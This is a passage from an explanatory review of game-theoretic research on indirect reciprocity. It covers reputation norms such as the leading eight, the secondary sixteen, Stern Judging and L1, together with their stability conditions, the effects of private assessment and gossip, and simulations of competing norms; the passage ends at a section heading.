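The derivation left open the possibility that a bad donor should refuse a good recipient. For bad reputations to die out, this refusal must make the donor good, even though the same refusal by a good donor is the offence the norm is supposed to deter. This can work if a bad reputation acts as a suspension. The offender goes one turn as donor without giving help and one turn as recipient without receiving it, then returns to good standing.

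This choice fixes only four verdicts:

- A good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
- A good donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- A bad donor who refuses a good recipient becomes good.

The verdict on a bad donor who helps a good recipient is now free as well, because refusing restores the donor's reputation without lowering their payoff, and helping cannot do better. Four free verdicts give 2⁴ = 16 norms, which Murase and Hilbe call the secondary sixteen. The simplest is S16, or Forgiver. A good donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, and every other act makes the donor good, so bad people regain a good reputation the next time they are donors, whatever they do.

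The sixteen norms need b > 2c. A good donor who refuses a good recipient saves c at once and saves c again at their next turn as donor, when the norm requires them to refuse. In between they miss one benefit, so the first refusal gains them 2c and loses them b. In terms of Δv, a good person receives b more than a bad one but also has to give help that costs c, so a good reputation is worth only b − c, which must exceed c.

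None of these norms could be second-order. A good donor has to help a good recipient and a bad donor has to refuse to, so the action rule must use the donor's own reputation. The assessment rule must use it too, because refusing a good recipient makes a good donor bad and a bad donor good. Among the leading eight, only the action rules of L1 and L2 use the donor's reputation, and it affects the action only when the recipient is bad.

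The secondary sixteen also lose more cooperation to mistakes. If observers wrongly label someone bad under one of the leading eight, that person is refused help once, on average, before regaining a good reputation. Under the secondary sixteen, the person also refuses to help someone else, so the mistake causes two refusals. By Murase and Hilbe's formula, the share of encounters without help is about 2μₑ + μ under the leading eight and 3μₑ + 2μ under the secondary sixteen. If both error rates are 1 per cent, these shares are about 3 and 5 per cent.

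Of the 2,080 distinct deterministic norms, 24 can sustain full cooperation, and only two of these do not depend on the donor's own reputation. No others can sustain it, however large the benefit. Murase and Hilbe checked this both by proof and by computer.

### Verdicts that depend partly on chance

Observers don't always judge the same act in the same way. Murase and Hilbe suggest that a verdict might depend on someone's mood or even the weather, and they represent such influences by letting R take any value between 0 and 1. There are then infinitely many assessment rules, and nobody can test them one by one. But the derivation above still works if inequalities take the place of the fixed verdicts. When bad donors help good recipients, a norm is stable with full cooperation in the limit of rare errors if

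- R(G,G,C) = 1,
- R(G,B,D) + R(B,G,C) > 1,
- [1 − R(G,G,D)] b > c R(B,G,C),
- [R(B,G,C) − R(B,G,D)] b > c R(B,G,C), and
- [R(G,B,C) − R(G,B,D)] b < c R(B,G,C),

and if the action between two bad people is whichever one pays better. The second line ensures that bad reputations die out. The other inequalities compare c with what the donor's action does for their reputation, given that a good reputation is now worth b/R(B,G,C). The leading eight are the members of this family in which every R is 0 or 1.

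Only assessments can be probabilistic in an evolutionarily stable norm. If donors following an action rule helped half the time in some context, the rule could be optimal only if helping and refusing gave equal payoffs. Donors who always helped or always refused in that context would then do just as well, so the rule would not be stable.

The inequalities allow some leniency. Suppose b = 2c and bad donors always regain a good reputation by helping. Observers can then excuse almost half of good donors' refusals to help good recipients, and donors still prefer to help. This reduces the harm when someone means to help and fails. Under the leading eight, about two acts of help are lost for each such failure, the failed act and the help later refused to the person who failed. With this much leniency, the loss is about one and a half acts.

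A community also does not have to accept justified defection every time. Suppose observers always approve of helping and always condemn refusing a good recipient, but approve of refusing a bad recipient only half the time. Bad reputations still die out. Half the good donors who refuse Bob become bad, but he recovers every time he helps. A good donor who refuses Bob loses b/2 on average through damage to their reputation, so donors keep refusing bad recipients only if b/2 < c. The norm is therefore stable when b lies between c and 2c. Above 2c, donors would rather help everyone to protect their reputations, which is the same problem that image scoring has. The norm also corrects errors more slowly, since each mistaken bad label causes two refusals on average instead of one.

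The secondary sixteen belong to a similar family. Let r be the chance that refusing a good recipient restores a bad donor's reputation, and suppose that helping is no more likely to restore it. The threshold is then b > (1 + r)c, so lowering r from 1 toward 0 can reduce it from 2c almost to c. But bad reputations then last longer, and each mistaken label causes 2/r refusals. With r = ½, the threshold is b > 1.5c and each mistaken label causes four refusals.

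### Norms that also change the recipient's reputation

In all of these norms the recipient keeps their old reputation. But people may sympathise with someone who was refused help, or may suspect that the person deserved it. Murase and Hilbe therefore added an assessment rule for recipients. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic norms, or 524,800 after they removed duplicates that differ only in their labels. Of these, 2,944 sustain full cooperation.

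Adding sympathy for the refused to any of the leading eight means that a bad recipient also becomes good after being refused. A bad person then recovers after their next encounter, whichever role they have in it. They are the recipient in only half of these encounters, so a bad reputation loses them b/2 on average rather than b, and cooperation requires b > 2c. Faster recovery therefore weakens the penalty for deliberate refusal, but it also limits the harm from mistakes, since a mistaken bad label now causes only half a refusal on average.

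Some of the 2,944 norms sustain full cooperation without justified defection. In a group of 128 norms that Murase and Hilbe label L′, a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether they help or refuse, as under Shunning. But the recipient becomes good after a refusal, so the number of bad people doesn't grow. These norms are stable when b > 2c. The principle that refusing a bad person must be acceptable therefore holds only if the refusal leaves the recipient bad.

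### Costly punishment and costly apology

Glynatsi and colleagues add a third action to helping and refusing: costly punishment (P), in which the donor pays α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Full cooperation still requires good donors to help good recipients, but a good donor can now refuse or punish a bad recipient, and a bad donor can help, refuse or punish a good one. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 classes of norm. For deterministic verdicts and rare errors, their formulas give the following conditions, assuming b > c throughout.

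| Good donor meets bad recipient | Bad donor meets good recipient | Δv | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | helps | b | b > c |
| punishes | helps | b + β | b + β > α |
| refuses | refuses | b − c | b > 2c |
| punishes | refuses | b − c + β | b + β > 2c and b + β > c + α |
| refuses | punishes | b − c + α | b + α > 2c |
| punishes | punishes | b − c + α + β | b + α + β > 2c |

In every class, any action that costs less than the prescribed one must lead to a bad reputation. The leading eight belong to the class in the top row, and the secondary sixteen to the class in which neither donor helps or punishes.

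Punishing bad recipients makes a good reputation more valuable, because bad people lose β as well as missing out on b. When errors are very rare this hardly matters, since b > c is already enough if good donors refuse bad recipients and bad donors help good ones. It can matter when errors are common. Suppose one verdict in ten is wrong, c = 1 and b = 1.1. Cooperation under Stern Judging would require b > 1.25, so it fails. If donors instead punish bad recipients, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and only punishing them counts as good, Δv rises to 1.3. Helping a good recipient is then worth 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, just above its cost. However, the average encounter yields only 0.04 for the two people together, because nine in ten create b − c = 0.1 and the tenth destroys α + β = 0.5.

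In two of the classes, a bad donor must punish a good recipient to regain a good reputation. "Punishment" is a misleading name, because the recipient has done nothing wrong. The act serves as an apology, since it shows that the donor is willing to give up α of its payoff. A donor that refuses loses nothing but stays bad.

The apology supports cooperation by lowering the payoff of being bad. Without its cost α, as under the secondary sixteen, a bad donor saves the cost of helping, so a good reputation is worth only b − c. With that cost, a good reputation is worth b − c + α if good donors simply refuse bad recipients. This equals b, the value under the leading eight, when α = c, and exceeds b when α > c. The harm to the victim does not add to this incentive, because bad donors are too rare to affect what a good person can expect to receive. Any other action with the same cost to the donor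 would give the same incentive. For the community, the helpful apology of the leading eight is clearly better, because it creates b − c while the harmful one destroys α + β.

### Groups of three or more

Many joint tasks involve more than one donor and one recipient. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exhaustive search with a three-player public goods game. Each player can contribute one unit to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor m between 1 and 3 and divided equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only m/3 of their own unit, so withholding always earns a player more within a single game.

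Players and observers must now consider two co-players, who can both be good, both be bad, or be one of each. Combined with the player's own reputation, this gives six contexts. An assessment rule needs 12 verdicts, one for each of the two actions in each context, and an action rule prescribes one action per context, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of the two rules. Wei and colleagues set each error rate at 2 per cent and found 656 stable combinations with some cooperation at m = 2. Lowering m to 1.5 left 250, and lowering it to 1.1 left 128. These 128 were also the most cooperative at m = 2, with payoffs above 91 per cent of the maximum.

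The 128 have the same five verdicts in common:

- If both co-players are good, a player who contributes becomes good, whatever their reputation was (two verdicts).
- If both co-players are good, a player who withholds becomes bad, whatever their reputation was (two verdicts).
- If exactly one co-player is bad, a good player who withholds stays good (one verdict).

Each of the other seven verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 assessment rules, each with one stable cooperative action rule. Wei and colleagues summarise the pattern as "all good, help; one bad, halt".

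To sustain full cooperation, good players must stop contributing when even one of their two co-players is bad. A rare free-rider nearly always plays with two good people, each of whom sees one good co-player and one bad one. If they kept contributing, the free-rider would collect 2m/3 in every game, and its bad reputation would not reduce its payoff. Groups with two bad players hardly ever form, so norms can differ freely in how they treat them, just as the leading eight differ in how they treat encounters between two bad people.

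The five fixed verdicts correspond to the five that the leading eight share. A game with n players has 4n verdicts, so fixing these five leaves 2⁴ⁿ⁻⁵ possible assessment rules: 8 for pairs, 128 for groups of three and 2,048 for groups of four. Wei and colleagues found 2,048 in their search of four-player games. They call the pattern necessary and sufficient for cooperation. The other 528 combinations at m = 2 suggest that it is necessary only for cooperation that is nearly complete and stable when contributions earn little.

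Mistakes reduce payoffs more in groups than in pairs. Each player has two co-players who might be bad, and one bad co-player is enough to stop the player from contributing. When errors are rare, the average payoff falls short of the maximum by a fraction of about 3μₑ + 2μ, where μ includes only errors in which observers label a good player as bad. For the leading eight in pairs, the shortfall is about 2μₑ + μ.

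In the three-player game, a population can also get stuck with mostly bad reputations, whereas in the two-player game reputations recover from any starting point. The three-player equation for the share of good people is cubic and can have two stable solutions. Under 12 of the 128 norms, a population that starts with too few good people ends up with almost everyone bad, because a bad player rarely finds two good co-players and so has few chances to regain a good reputation. This happened only when observers were far more likely to mislabel good players as bad than the reverse. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, populations did not get stuck as long as mislabeling good players as bad was at most 20 times as common as the reverse.

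Wei and colleagues also asked two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in this game. Both mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as image scoring does. Given an explanation of the leading eight, they accepted withholding more often, but mainly when both co-players were bad. They seldom accepted it when only one was bad, the case that matters for stability.

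### Agents that learn from experience

For the trial-and-error learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, the condition corresponding to b > c is γ > c/b, where γ is the weight they place on future rewards. In this model, both agents in a pair decide whether to help. An agent who wrongly refuses saves c now. In the next round, a good co-player refuses to help the agent, who therefore loses b. The agent helps anyway and becomes good again. Because the loss comes one round later, it counts as γb, so refusing is unprofitable if γb > c. The free verdicts don't affect this comparison, so all eight norms have the same condition.

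The same reasoning gives a stricter condition for the secondary sixteen. After the wrongful refusal, the agent loses b in the next round but also saves c by refusing again, so stability requires γ(b − c) > c, or γ > c/(b − c). The paper derives the same condition for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy for two agents who meet repeatedly. They cooperate if both made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise. If one of them defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. A wrongful refusal under the secondary sixteen has the same consequences for the offender, although a different partner retaliates.

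These conditions guarantee that agents who have learned to cooperate will keep cooperating, but not that agents will learn to cooperate. An agent surrounded by defectors gains nothing by helping, so universal defection is stable too. The simulated agents still escaped it, which the paper attributes to chance. They updated their behaviour after small batches of encounters, and random variation between batches sometimes made helping look worthwhile.

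## What happens when observers disagree and all norms compete

The leading eight differ only in how they treat encounters with bad recipients. These differences hardly matter when everyone agrees and errors are rare, but under private assessment they determine whether a disagreement dies out or spreads.

### Following one mistaken opinion

Suppose a community follows one of the leading eight norms and everyone watches every encounter. Everyone considers everyone good, except that Dave mistakenly considers Bob bad. Alice considers Bob good and helps him. Carol sees one good person helping another, so she still considers Alice good, but Dave sees a good donor helping a bad recipient.

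L1 judges such a donor good, so Dave's opinion of Alice doesn't change. He is still wrong about Bob, but his mistake affects nobody else's reputation, and it disappears the next time Bob helps someone.

Under L2 and L6, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Dave now considers both Bob and Alice bad, while everyone else considers them good. If Alice then helps Bob a second time, Dave sees a bad donor help a bad recipient. Under L2, he then considers her good again. Under L6, he considers her bad until she helps someone he considers good or refuses someone he considers bad.

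The effect on a whole community depends on the same two verdicts. Suppose Dave wrongly considers a share x of people bad, while everyone else considers everyone good and therefore helps everyone. The last column shows how likely he is to consider a donor bad after the donor next helps someone, if he makes no new mistakes.

| Norms | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Chance that Dave considers the donor bad |
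|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 | good | good | 0 |
| L4, L7 | good | bad | x² |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | x(1 − x) |
| L6, L8 | bad | bad | x |

If x is 10 per cent, one round of helping reduces it to zero under L1 and L3, to 1 per cent under L4 and L7, and to only 9 per cent under L2 and L5. Under L6 and L8 it doesn't fall at all, so new mistakes keep adding to the old ones. Lee and colleagues studied a version of the leading eight in which reputations and help vary continuously. They also found that how fast a community recovers from a single disagreement depends mainly on how it judges a good donor who helps a bad recipient.

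Dave's mistake can also damage his own reputation. If he is the donor when he meets Bob, he refuses to help, and everyone else sees a good person refuse another good person. They now consider Dave bad and, on average, refuse him once before he regains his good reputation. When assessment errors are rare and occur at rate μ, donors refuse to help in a fraction of about 2μ of encounters under L1, L3, L4 and L7, twice as often as under public assessment.

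### Three types of norm

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) analysed what happens when everyone makes such mistakes. They tracked the share of others who consider each person good and whether that person considers themselves good. They derived an equation for how these are distributed across a large population, solved it numerically, and found nearly the same distributions in simulations of 501 people. The leading eight fell into three types.

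Under **type 1** norms (L1, L3, L4 and L7), a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Nearly everyone sees most people as good and the same small minority as bad. As assessment errors become rare, cooperation becomes complete apart from implementation errors.

Under the type 2 norms (L2 and L5), a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad, but a bad donor who does so becomes good. Disagreements spread for a while before they fade. Many people have mixed reputations, and donors help in only about 80 per cent of encounters even when assessment errors are rare.

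Under **Type 3 norms (L6 and L8)**, a donor who helps a bad recipient always becomes bad. Under Stern Judging (L6), about half of the others see any given person as good, and under L8 fewer than half do, so donors help at most half the time.

A short calculation shows why Stern Judging ends up at one half. A donor helps the people they consider good and refuses the rest, and an observer approves if they would have treated the recipient the same way. Carol and Dave therefore agree about Alice if they agreed about the last person she met, unless exactly one of them makes an assessment error. This happens with probability ν = 2μ(1 − μ). If a is the chance that two people agree about a third, then in the long run

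a = (1 − ν)a + ν(1 − a),

which gives a = ½ at any error rate above zero. Two people's opinions of a third then match no more often than two coin flips. Smaller errors only make the decline slower.

*Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) shows image matrices from simulations of 100 people. Under Simple Standing, the plot has vertical stripes, because most observers have the same opinion of a given person. Stern Judging doesn't produce such stripes.

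Under Stern Judging with private assessment, someone who never helps has as good a reputation as anyone else. Any given observer considers half of the people they refuse to be bad, so half the population considers them good. They receive as much help as followers of the norm without giving any, so defectors can invade at any benefit. L8 distinguishes defectors only slightly better and keeps them out only if the benefit is at least five to ten times the cost. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) also describes L6 and L8 as strict norms that cannot sustain cooperation once people disagree.

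The second type produces less cooperation than the first, but L2 and L5 keep out unconditional helpers over a wider range of benefits. Suppose everyone considers Bob bad. Someone who follows L2 refuses to help him and stays good, while someone who helps everybody helps him and becomes bad. Under the first type, both stay good, which prevents disagreements from spreading but also lets unconditional helpers keep their reputations.

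### Why a larger benefit can destabilise cooperation

For norms of the first type, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that when assessment errors are rare and no other errors occur, followers do better than both unconditional helpers and defectors only if b is between c and 2c. Under public assessment, b has no such upper limit.

The limit arises because a donor who considers a recipient bad can't reliably tell whether others do too. About a fraction 2μ of all opinions are bad. Half of these are mistakes that almost nobody else shares, and the other half concern people who really did refuse someone good and whom nearly everyone considers bad. So when Alice considers Bob bad, a given observer is about as likely to consider him good as bad. Refusing him therefore carries the same risk as under a public norm that approves of such refusals only half the time, and again it is worthwhile only if b is below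 2c.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, worked out this dependence for any degree of agreement. They use h for the share of good opinions and h_G for the chance that one person considers Bob good given that another does. h_G equals 1 under public assessment and h when opinions are independent. For a norm of up to second order, h and h_G are enough to calculate whether donors should follow the discriminating rule. It doesn't matter whether people came to agree by watching the same events, gossiping or consulting an institution.

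If opinions are independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. Alice's opinion of Bob then gives her no information about Carol's opinion of him, so helping Bob improves Alice's reputation by the same amount whether she considers him good or bad. She therefore has no reason to treat good and bad recipients differently, and image scoring has this problem even under public assessment.

A separate argument in the same paper applies to norms of any order. An observer whose opinions are independent of the donor's cannot distinguish a donor who follows the norm from one who helps at random at the population's average rate. Random helpers therefore receive just as much help as norm followers and can spread by chance. This rules out a stable population in which everyone follows the same cooperative norm, but a mixture of strategies might be stable. In some earlier models, followers of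 Simple Standing coexisted with unconditional helpers and kept defectors out, but it is unknown whether such a mixture could resist a wider range of rivals.

Opinions are independent if each encounter has only one observer. If everyone watches every encounter and 2 per cent of assessments are wrong, people agree under Simple Standing, where h_G is about 0.98, but not under Stern Judging, where it is only 0.5.

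### Spreading among defectors

Simple Standing (L3) has trouble spreading among defectors, as it does under public assessment, even when it is stable once everyone follows it. Murase and Hilbe simulated populations of 50 people in which a single norm competed with unconditional helpers and defectors. Followers of L3 cooperated well with each other, but they almost never took over a population of defectors, so the norm was rare in the long run. L1, L2 and L7 also achieved high cooperation, and they were common.

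L1 and L3 differ mainly in how observers judge a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. The donor stays bad under L1 but becomes good under L3. This encounter is rare in a cooperative community but usual among defectors.

Suppose a single follower of L3 watches a large population of defectors and considers a share g of them good. A defector becomes good by refusing to help someone bad, and bad by refusing to help someone good. The share must therefore satisfy g = 1 − g, so g is one half. Errors don't change this, because they are equally likely in both directions. The follower keeps losing payoff by helping defectors, who never help anyone.

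Under L1, a defector is good after refusing someone only if they were good already and the recipient was bad. With assessment errors, g satisfies

g = μ + (1 − 2μ)g(1 − g).

If 1 per cent of assessments are wrong, g is about 9 per cent. A few followers of L1 can therefore help mainly each other and earn more than the defectors around them. The two norms still differ when defectors are rare. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate that a share of about μ of observers consider an occasional defector good under L1 and L7, compared with 3μ under L3 and L4.

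Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, tested the eight norms against defectors on social networks. Any two players can meet, but a player can learn a stranger's reputation only by asking one of the stranger's neighbours. Each neighbour witnesses an act with probability δ. Players can copy the most successful strategy either among their neighbours or in the whole population. If information is complete and free of errors, all eight norms maintain high cooperation.

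With less reliable information, the weakest norms were L3 to L6, under which a bad person becomes good by refusing to help another bad person. When people copied strategies from the whole population, these norms failed if δ was below 0.25 and needed a δ of about 0.4 for nearly full cooperation. They also started to lose when defectors made up 25 per cent of the initial population, or 40 per cent if people copied only their neighbours. The other four norms could recover even if most people started as defectors. L7 and L8 did best overall, because under L1 and L2 people with bad reputations try to restore them by helping everyone, including defectors.

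L8 succeeds here but fails in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, perhaps because people in that model rely only on their own opinions, whereas here they consult someone else's before they act. Podder and colleagues' main results cover only invasion by defectors, so they don't show how well the norms resist people who help everybody.

Copying only neighbours generally favoured cooperation. Only the few people nearby can then imitate a successful defector, which gives others time to learn about the defector's behaviour and refuse to help.

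### All 2,080 norms in one population

Earlier simulations usually let a norm compete only with unconditional helpers and defectors. In one such study, *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that the leading eight no longer reliably sustained cooperation. But such simulations can leave out norms that would displace the one under study, or intermediate norms that would help it spread.

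Murase and Hilbe therefore let all 2,080 distinct norms of up to third order compete. In their main simulations, everyone in a population of 50 watches every donation game and forms private opinions, and the only mistakes are assessment errors. Occasionally one person switches to a norm drawn at random from the full set. Otherwise, people compare payoffs and tend to copy those who earn more. A new norm either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arises.

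Because new norms rarely appear, the population nearly always follows a single norm until another replaces it. To find out how common each norm is in the long run, Murase and Hilbe needed the probability that any norm would replace any other. For each pair, they simulated all 49 possible mixtures of the two norms, five times each. They ran about 5.5 × 10⁸ simulations by their count (their formula gives 5.3 × 10⁸), each with about a million donation games, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

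When only the 36 second-order norms competed, cooperation was close to zero at every error rate tested, and most of the common norms were versions of always defecting. With all third-order norms, cooperation was higher but still below 20 per cent. L1 to L5 and L7 were among the most common individual norms, but the uncooperative norms were much more numerous and together prevailed most of the time.

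The population tends to go through a cycle:

1. L1, L2 or L7 replaces defection, since their followers recognise defectors and mostly help each other.
2. Unconditional helpers spread among the followers, either directly or after another norm has taken over.
3. Defectors take over from the unconditional helpers, who never refuse them.

The second step happens because followers of L1 can hardly tell unconditional helpers from fellow followers of L1. In the main simulations, b = 5, c = 1 and 1 per cent of assessments are wrong. By Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas for a large population, a follower of L1 then earns about 3.92 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. An unconditional helper, who never refuses anyone by mistake, earns 3.95. In a population of 50, this difference is so small that chance largely determines which of the two takes over.

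When more norms compete, a norm also has more ways to spread. L3 and L4 are bad at invading defectors, but they can displace L2 and can spread by chance among followers of L1 and L7. They are therefore fairly common in the full simulation, though L3 almost never emerges when its only rivals are unconditional helpers and defectors. Once established, they too can be invaded by unconditional helpers.

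The way new norms arise probably makes cooperation even harder to maintain. Every distinct norm is equally likely to appear, and 136 of the 2,080 prescribe always helping, so a random switch is 136 times as likely to produce an unconditional helper as a follower of L1. In a simulation with only three strategies, both are equally likely. Real people probably don't choose norms at random from a complete list, so the 20 per cent figure is better evidence of how fragile these norms are than of how often to expect cooperation in practice.

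### Making the leading eight more generous

Unconditional helpers do well among followers of L1 partly because they never refuse anyone by mistake. Followers might therefore benefit from being more forgiving. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested two ways to do this in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. With assessment generosity, an observer who should judge a donor bad sometimes judges them good. With action generosity, a donor who should refuse sometimes helps.

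The first simulated population had 90 people, split equally among followers of L1, unconditional helpers and defectors. Observers mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5 per cent of the time. In the simulations with generosity, it occurred in 5 per cent of the cases where it was possible.

| Generosity of L1 followers | Followers' opinions of each other that are bad | Followers' opinions of defectors that are good |
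|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| In assessments | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| In actions | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Forgiving assessments made followers think worse of one another. Suppose Dave privately forgives a defector but Carol does not. When Carol refuses to help the defector, Dave thinks she has refused a good person. A forgiving opinion that others don't share has the same effect as a mistake. Generous acts don't cause this problem, because everyone can see them and all help is good under L1.

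Schmid and colleagues then let people change strategies in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Without generosity, the population followed L1 30 per cent of the time and defected 65.8 per cent of the time. Assessment generosity raised defection to 78.6 per cent, and action generosity raised it to 67.0 per cent. Both made L1 slightly better at resisting unconditional helpers, as intended, but had a larger effect in making it less able to displace defectors.

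Of the eight, only L7 benefited from action generosity, which increased its share from 24.3 to 27.4 per cent. The best rate of generosity was about 8 per cent, and even then defection was the most common outcome. L3 to L6 and L8 failed to evolve at any level of generosity. Under norms that disapprove of helping bad people, a generous donor risks losing both the cost of helping and a good reputation.

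L1 was common in Murase and Hilbe's competition among three strategies but did worse here. Errors were five times as frequent in these simulations, so the two results are compatible.

### Many groups instead of one

Dividing the population into groups changed the outcome much more. Murase and Hilbe repeated their simulations with many groups of 50 people. People play with and judge only members of their own group. They usually copy members of their own group too, but occasionally copy someone from another group. As a result, nearly everyone in a group follows the same norm, but norms can differ between groups.

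With second-order norms, cooperation still tended to stay below 50 per cent because most groups defected. With all third-order norms available, it came close to 100 per cent for a wide range of benefits and error rates. In a typical run with b = 3 and 2 per cent errors, defection was dominant at first, but groups gradually adopted L1 or a variant with the same assessments in which bad donors refuse bad recipients. L3, L7 and other norms of the first type could become more common later, but only very slowly, because their payoffs are almost the same as L1's. L2 and L5 stayed rare because norms of the first type displaced them.

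Groups interrupt the cycle after its second step. Unconditional helpers can still take over a single group by chance, but some other groups are defecting. In these simulations, someone who earns π copies a person who earns π′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(π − π′)). If b = 3 and c = 1, a member of a group of unconditional helpers earns 2 and a member of a defecting group earns 0, so the helper has about a 12 per cent chance of copying the defector when the two compare payoffs. In the helpers' group, a defector earns more than anyone else, and defection soon spreads through the group. The group's payoffs then collapse, and its members start to copy people from more successful groups, including those that follow L1.

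Followers of L1 also sometimes copy defectors, but a defector in their group gets a bad reputation and earns little. The few remaining defecting groups therefore remove unconditional helpers while leaving L1 mostly intact. In a single population, no defectors are left once everyone follows L1, so unconditional helpers can spread unchecked until defection returns everywhere.

This works only if there are enough groups for some to keep defecting. In simulations with a limited number of groups, Murase and Hilbe found a transition from low to high cooperation as the number of groups increased. The norm must also be able to invade a defecting group. L1 can do this but second-order norms cannot, which is why taking the donor's own reputation into account made such a difference.

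L1 had received little attention before. Of the leading eight norms, its judgements depend least on context. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good donor refuses a bad recipient. Observers who disagree about the recipient can therefore still agree that a donor who helped is good.

### When people share their opinions

Stern Judging fails because people's opinions drift apart, so it should recover if they talk to each other. In a gossip model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, people first judge each other independently. They then repeatedly pick someone to talk about, and one person adopts the other's opinion. The longer the gossip lasts, measured by τ, the less they disagree:

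1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

Opinions are independent at τ = 0, and the model approaches public assessment as τ grows. Kawakatsu and colleagues calculated how much gossip Stern Judging needs to keep out unconditional helpers and defectors. Murase and Hilbe derived the same threshold and showed that this much gossip also protects the norm against every other action rule.

Stability requires surprisingly little gossip. If b = 5c and 2 per cent of assessments are wrong, their formula gives a threshold of τ ≈ 0.11, which removes only about a tenth of the disagreement. At this threshold, however, only 56 per cent of opinions are good, so donors help in 56 per cent of encounters, compared with 94 per cent at τ = 1. In their 2024 study of all 2,080 norms, Murase and Hilbe wrote that Stern Judging generally succeeds only if opinions are perfectly synchronised. These results suggest that partial agreement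 can be enough when the norm is already established, but they don't show that Stern Judging would win against thousands of competitors.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models groups whose members share all their opinions, through either rapid gossip or an institution that announces its verdicts. People also meet members of other groups, whose opinions may differ. In this model, Stern Judging was a stronger competitor than image scoring, Shunning or Simple Standing. A group that follows Stern Judging can start as a minority and still absorb everyone else, as people move to the group with higher payoffs.

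To see why, consider two groups of equal size in which everyone follows the discriminating action rule. Let g₁₂ be the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and define g₁₁, g₂₁ and g₂₂ in the same way. Group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

The first term compares how well the groups cooperate internally. The second compares how much help each receives from the other.

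Suppose group 1 follows Stern Judging, group 2 follows Simple Standing, and assessment errors are the only mistakes. Members of each group approve of almost everything their fellow members do, so g₁₁ and g₂₂ are equal and the first term disappears. But the groups sometimes disagree about a recipient. Group 2 disapproves of members of group 1 only when they refuse to help someone group 2 considers good. Group 1 disapproves of members of group 2 when they refuse to help someone group 1 considers good, and also when they help someone it considers bad. Group 1 therefore judges outsiders more harshly, so its members receive more help from group 2 than they give. Since the two groups are equally cooperative internally, Stern Judging spreads here because of this imbalance.

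If people cannot change groups, having many groups reduces cooperation, even when all of them follow Stern Judging. Disagreement accumulates between groups as it does between individuals, until two groups agree about a person only half the time. With K groups of equal size and rare errors, donors nearly always help members of their own group and help half of the others, so the overall rate of cooperation is (1 + 1/K)/2, or 75 per cent for two groups and 60 per cent for five.

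The incentive to cooperate weakens as well. With K groups, followers earn more than defectors only if b/c exceeds (K + 1)/2, which is 1.5 for two groups, 3 for five and 5.5 for ten. Kessinger and colleagues found that people can partly avoid this loss by interacting mainly with their own group. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations, people interact only with their own group, so disagreements between groups never arise. However, members of the same group do not share opinions in these simulations, and L1 succeeds while Stern Judging does not.

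## Norms that also use an earlier reputation

L1 succeeds where second-order norms fail because its observers also consider the donor's previous reputation. They could look back one step further. In *The simple logic of cooperation*, Fernando Santos writes that he and his colleagues started by asking whether observers should judge two refusals alike if one donor refuses to help someone who is repeatedly bad and another refuses someone who was good until recently.

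In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) simulated every norm that can make this distinction. They found that Stern Judging, which ignores earlier reputations, leads to about as much cooperation as the best of the norms that use them.

### What an earlier reputation adds

In the main version of the model, the fourth input is the recipient's previous reputation, so there are 65,536 fourth-order assessment rules. Donors know both current reputations and the recipient's previous one. An action rule therefore covers eight combinations, and there are 2⁸ = 256 action rules, compared with 16 at third order. A variant uses the donor's previous reputation instead and has the same number of assessment and action rules.

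Under one of the new norms, observers apply Simple Standing if the recipient was good before they were last judged, and Stern Judging if the recipient was already bad. Alice can therefore help Bob without blame if he has just lost his good reputation, but she becomes bad by helping him if he has been judged bad twice in a row. Under any third-order norm, observers would have to judge her the same way in both cases.

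### Simulating all the rules

Santos and colleagues gave each assessment rule its own population of 50 people, with b = 5 and c = 1. Only the action rules evolved, so the norms didn't compete with each other, unlike in Murase and Hilbe's simulations.

Everyone started with a random action rule and random reputations. After each game, a bystander gave the donor a new reputation, and the whole population learned it. People revised their action rules one at a time. With probability 1/50, the person revising switched to a rule drawn at random from all 256. Otherwise, they compared their average payoff over 100 games with someone else's, and were more likely to copy that person's rule the further their own payoff fell below that person's.

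Implementation errors and assessment errors each had a 1 per cent rate. Donors and bystanders also misread someone's public reputation 1 per cent of the time.

The cooperation index is the share of encounters over the whole simulation in which the donor helped. It includes periods when cooperation had collapsed, so a norm scores well only if cooperation evolves under it and lasts.

About 2 per cent of the third-order rules (roughly 5 of 256) had an index above 90 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the fourth-order rules (roughly 131 of 65,536). The number of successful rules grew about 26-fold, while the number of possible rules grew 256-fold. The smaller share would matter if a community picked its rule at random, but if it could choose the best rule, the fourth-order set offered no clear improvement.

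### Why Simple Standing stops working

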